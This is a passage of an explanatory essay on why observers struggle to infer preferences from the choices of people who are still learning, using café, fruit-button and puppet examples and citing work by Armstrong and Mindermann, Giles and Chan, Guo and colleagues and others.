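Even an observer that watches forever may never learn how much better her favourite is. Suppose she goes to the new café every day from the start. She has no regret if both cafés have a reward of 0.5, and none if the new café has a reward of 1 and the regular one 0. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the observer's safest estimate is 0.75 for the new café and 0.25 for the regular one, which is off by 0.25 for each café whichever case is true. This error stays the same every day, so no method can guarantee that the average error shrinks.

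This matters when circumstances change. If the new café moves ten minutes further away, a robot that orders her coffee has to know whether the better coffee is worth the wait. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that identifying only the best option might not be very useful in practice.

They get a stronger result for a learner who makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimates, provided that those estimates converge on the true rewards. She never gives up the worse café completely, and the worse it is, the less often she goes. The observer can therefore look for the rewards that would produce her choices so far. With two options, a and b, this gives

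R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) · ln(share of a / share of b)

With β = 5, a learner who has settled down and goes to the new café on 73% of visits must value it about 0.2 more than the regular one. If she split her first 20 visits evenly between the two and went to the new one 73% of the time afterwards, the observer would estimate the difference at about 0.15 after 100 visits and 0.19 after 1,000. The estimate improves because later choices dilute the early ones, which stay in the record.

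This result requires strong assumptions. The observer has to know β, and the guarantee starts only once the person has tried every option. The bound is also loose if she chooses some options very rarely. Most importantly, she has to keep choosing the worse café at a steady rate, which in this example means about 0.05 fewer good coffees per visit forever. The observer learns the size of the difference from these continuing mistakes, so a person who stopped making them would reveal less, even though she would be better off.

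### People who settle on the wrong option

A person can settle on one option without her average regret falling to zero. The greedy coffee drinker who never goes back to the new café has settled, and an observer would see no difference between her and someone who had tried both cafés thoroughly. But she loses 0.2 good coffees per visit on average. She had a 43% chance of ending up this way, so her expected long-run regret is about 0.086 per visit. The bound 1 + f(T) still holds for her, but f(T) now grows in proportion to T, so the bound guarantees only that an observer that copies her will do about as badly as she does.

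This is why the encouraging result doesn't contradict the proof that a robot and a greedy learner can get stuck with the worse café. The proof concerns someone who stops trying options too early, and the encouraging result assumes that she doesn't. A robot can also make that assumption false for someone who would have satisfied it on her own, by keeping her from the coffees she would have learned from.

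The error therefore fades only if

1. her estimates converge on what the options are really worth to her;
2. she keeps trying the alternatives until they do;
3. the options and their rewards stay the same in the meantime;
4. her later choices outweigh the early ones in the observer's calculation.

People may not meet these conditions even after long experience. The commuters who found better routes during the Tube strike had been making the same journey every working day, but had apparently not tried enough alternatives. False beliefs can also prevent convergence if they keep people away from the experience that would correct them. Yao and colleagues found the same limit for recommender systems. Curiosity may never fade, since the reader who opened the story about cheese may click on similar headlines for years.

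The requirement that nothing changes is also hard to meet outside a laboratory. A new café, job or series makes her a beginner again. Most of the food-delivery customers described earlier can't have finished exploring after so few orders, and an observer that waited for them to settle might have no data left.

Early choices can also outweigh later ones for a long time. If a listener has tried 30 more comedy episodes than history episodes, an observer that gives every play the same weight needs 30 more history plays to return to even odds.

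### Throwing early choices away

A simple response is to ignore the first few choices, which serves much the same purpose as giving people practice rounds.

The café example with five visits left shows how much this can help. An observer that ignores the first visit to the new café makes no mistake at that step, but it may then treat her second choice as noisily optimal, with 10% random choices. If she returns to the new café, the observer gives that café a 93% chance of being the better one, when the correct figure is 64%. If she goes back to the regular café, it gives the new one a 3% chance, when the correct figure is 16%. On average, it now gives the new café a 48% chance, compared with 70% when it counted the first visit and 40% for the correct observer. Ignoring one visit removes most of the bias, but the observer is still far too confident.

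For the greedy coffee drinker, ignoring early choices makes the observer's error worse. Her one visit to the new café, on the morning of the long queue, explains why she went to the regular café every time afterwards. Without it, the observer sees only visits to the regular café and can't tell that she ever tried the new one.

Early choices can also be the most informative part of the record if the observer knows how the person learns. Giles and Chan tested this on randomly generated problems with three to six situations and two actions in each. They measured how much an observer's uncertainty about the rewards fell as it watched a simulated person take 200 routes. The observer learned less from each route of a learner than from each route of someone who had settled, but it learned more from the learner's routes in total. In most cases this advantage appeared within the first 30 routes.

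Their explanation is that the behaviour of someone who has settled keeps giving clear evidence about one question, how to do best, while a learner's behaviour gives weaker evidence about many questions, because each change in it reflects what she thought of a particular experience. For some learners, the information per route peaked near the beginning. Giles and Chan suggest that a change is easier to trace to its cause when the learner has had only a few experiences.

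This advantage isn't universal. In their slippery grid, the learner could be more informative than someone who had settled when people chose noisily (β = 2), but was less informative when they chose precisely (β = 10). Discarding early choices is therefore a reasonable precaution if an observer can't model learning, but it wastes information if the observer can. Any observer should still keep those choices as a record of what the person has tried, even if it gives them no weight as evidence of what she likes.

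### Many explanations for the same behaviour

An observer that could recognise learning wouldn't need to wait or discard anything. There is a general argument that behaviour alone can't show whether someone is learning, or even what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into behaviour, so it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only her behaviour π and has to work backwards from

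p(R) = π

They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because they can choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are.

Suppose a woman visits both cafés and then goes to the new one every day. Every row of this table fits what she did.

| What she values | How she chooses |
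|---|---|
| Good coffee, which the new café serves more often | She tries both cafés and returns to the one she values more |
| Bad coffee, which the regular café serves more often | She tries both cafés and returns to the one she values less |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |
| Making exactly the visits she made | She always does what is most rewarding at that moment |

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Merely seeing her learn doesn't solve the problem either because, as they point out, a situation can include her whole history. "Return after a good coffee and leave after a bad one" is then just another behaviour that many combinations of rewards and planners fit.

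Choosing the simplest explanation may not lead the observer to the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the rewards and the planner. Any such program also determines the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The fixed routine is hardly longer than that description, while a realistic account of her tastes and biases is probably longer. Reversing both her values and her way of choosing adds only a few instructions, so the explanation that she wants bad coffee is about as simple as the explanation that she wants good coffee.

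This part of the argument is less secure than the one-line proof because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds for any reasonable language, but they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the rewards or the planner, which it can't deduce from its observations. The noisily optimal model is one such assumption. It rules out the fixed routine and the woman who wants bad coffee, but it also rules out learning. A weaker assumption would be that people usually return to things they enjoyed. This still rules out the woman who wants bad coffee, but it allows trial visits.

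The argument is correct, but it matters more for some questions than for others. An observer can rule out a taste for bad coffee without an experiment. It is much harder to tell from a viewing record whether someone who moved from comedies to thrillers discovered a taste for thrillers, changed her taste or was no longer curious about comedies. Asking her would help, but her answer is also behaviour, so the observer has to assume that she is honest and knows the reason.

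### Evidence in a change of mind

An observer can learn a lot from seeing people change what they do, given an assumption about how they respond to outcomes. Giles and Chan illustrate this with two actions, pictured here as buttons, and two fruits. Button A usually gives an apple and button B a banana, but with probability ε the person gets the other fruit. The observer sees which button she presses and which fruit she gets, and has to work out which fruit she prefers.

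If she doesn't yet know what the buttons do, her first press reveals nothing about her preference. But once she has pressed A and got an apple, she probably likes apples if she presses A again and probably doesn't if she switches to B. This holds however reliable the buttons are, because she is responding to the fruit she got.

Someone who already knows the buttons chooses between them based on which fruit each usually gives. If the buttons are reliable, pressing A is strong evidence that she likes apples. If each button gives either fruit half the time, she has no reason to prefer one button, so her choice isn't evidence of which fruit she likes.

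Suppose she values the fruit she likes at 1 and the other at −1, and makes Boltzmann choices with β = 2. If she is learning, she assigns each button the value of the fruit it last gave her, or 0 if she hasn't tried it. The table shows how strongly one press favours the correct fruit when she chooses as expected.

| Chance of getting the other fruit | Each press by someone who knows the buttons | Second press by a learner |
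|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 40% | 2.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

Giles and Chan confirmed the extreme case in a larger problem, designed so that someone who had settled would behave identically under four different reward functions. After 500 routes, an observer had learned nothing about that person's rewards. With β = 5, the observer had become practically certain of a learner's true rewards. They ran this only ten times on a problem built to produce the contrast, so it shows that the contrast is possible but not how common it is.

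The observer in these examples knows how the person learns. A real person might get an apple, enjoy it and then press B because she wants to see what it does or has had enough apple for now. An observer that expected her to repeat whatever she liked would conclude that she dislikes apples. Her change of mind is useful evidence only if the observer understands why people change their minds.

Guo and colleagues show that the timing of a change can also reveal how much worse an option is. Under successive elimination, the rule described earlier, someone with two options alternates between them until the average of one falls behind by

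2 · √(2 ln T / r)

where T is the total number of rounds planned and r is the number of times she has tried each option. The observer sees none of her rewards, but at the moment she drops an option it can infer that the difference is close to this threshold. If she plans 1,000 rounds and drops the option after 100 tries, it is about 0.74 worse. If she takes 400 tries to drop it, it is only about 0.37 worse. An observer that doesn't know how cautious she is can still compare two rejected options, since an option that lasts four times as long is about half as far behind.

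More exploration therefore gives the observer a better estimate. Guo and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks at nearly the same rate as it would if the observer had seen every reward, and that no method can do much better. But the learner's regret grows with every extra try of a worse option.

This fits the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that no method works for every learner whose average regret vanishes. Guo and colleagues describe one such learner whose choices can't show the size of the differences. She tries options at random for a period fixed in advance, then sticks with the one with the best average. Because the period is fixed, the timing of her decision contains no information.

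Guo and colleagues' method requires knowing the details of the learning rule. That is reasonable when the learner is an automated procedure, such as one that tests ways to charge a battery, which is one of the applications they simulate. But people explore partly at random, and they leave random explorers to future work.

### Stable tastes mistaken for learning

Marketing researchers have tried to separate learning from taste in records of what people buy. The distinction matters to them because economists usually estimate how much consumers benefit from a product by using its demand curve, which relates its price to how much people buy. According to *Learning Models*, a survey of this research, that method fails when consumers are learning, because demand then depends on what they know as well as what they like. For example, an advertisement could shift demand by informing consumers without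 changing their tastes.

A researcher who looks for learning can also overestimate it. Suppose half of all shoppers like coffee X and half like coffee Y, and all of them buy their favourite 90% of the time. Nobody is learning, yet 82% of shoppers who bought X last time buy X this time, compared with 18% of those who bought Y. This large difference arises because the last purchase indicates which coffee someone prefers. A model that assumes everyone started with the same opinion will wrongly attribute the difference to experience.

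Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012), in *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, tested for this error using purchase records and survey answers from the same consumers. The survey measured what they thought of the brands, so the researchers didn't have to infer all the differences in taste from purchases. Without the survey answers, their model "vastly overstated" learning about packaged goods. Including them significantly reduced the evidence for learning across the group and changed the results for individuals. *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models* also combines surveys with purchases, and reports that the standard model underestimates the importance of brand preferences and overestimates brand loyalty.

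This is good evidence that purchases alone can mislead in both directions. It agrees with the slippery-grid simulations, in which treating a settled person as a learner did about as much damage as treating a learner as settled. But shoppers may have bought these kinds of goods for years and have little left to learn, so the result is weaker evidence about someone's first month with a podcast app. The survey answers could also have hidden some learning, since a shopper's current opinion of a brand may be something she learned last year.

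### How children and adults read uninformed choices

People face the same problem as a preference learner when they try to work out what someone else likes. Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues (2017) studied how four- and five-year-olds deal with it in *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*. In the first of seven experiments, 16 children saw two puppets choose the same unfamiliar fruit. The experimenter explained that one puppet knew what both available fruits tasted like and the other had never tried them. After a bite, one puppet had said "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!", and the children had to say which puppet had said which.

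An observer that took every choice as a sign of liking would expect both puppets to say "Yum!" and would have to guess which one liked its choice. All 16 children picked the puppet who knew the fruits. In another experiment, one puppet changed its mind after tasting, and 15 of 16 children said it was the one who hadn't known the fruits.

The children could also reason backwards, though less reliably. When they knew only which puppet had said "Yuck!", 12 of 16 picked it as the one who hadn't tasted the fruit before, as did 12 of 16 other children in a repetition. When they knew only which puppet had changed its mind, 13 of 16 picked that one. These children used a change of mind as evidence of learning, much as the observer does with the apple and the banana.

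Jara-Ettinger and colleagues then varied what puppets knew about the effort a choice required. Both puppets chose a tomato at the top of a long flight of stairs over some corn within easy reach, but only one of them knew about the stairs. Asked who really liked tomatoes, 14 of 16 children chose the puppet who knew. In another version, the stairs were on the corn's side. The puppet who knew about them may have picked the tomato to avoid climbing, so the other puppet's choice is better evidence of a liking for tomatoes. Adults in an online survey recognised this, but the children split nine to seven in favour of the puppet who knew. An informed choice is not always better evidence of preference, and young children may miss this.

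The groups were small, and the difference between the two versions of the stairs experiment was not statistically significant. The children may also have used a simpler rule, such as assuming that people who don't know things tend to get them wrong. Because puppets have no real tastes, the experiments show how children interpret choices but not whether they would interpret real people's choices correctly.

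Even so, the results fit Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that people must share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. One of these assumptions seems to be that a person has to know what she likes before her choices can show it, and children apply it by the age of four or five. Designers could build the same assumption into a preference learner, but the learner would often lack the information the experimenter gave the children. A podcast app has a record of which history episodes it has played to a listener, but not of whether she grew up listening to history programmes on the radio.
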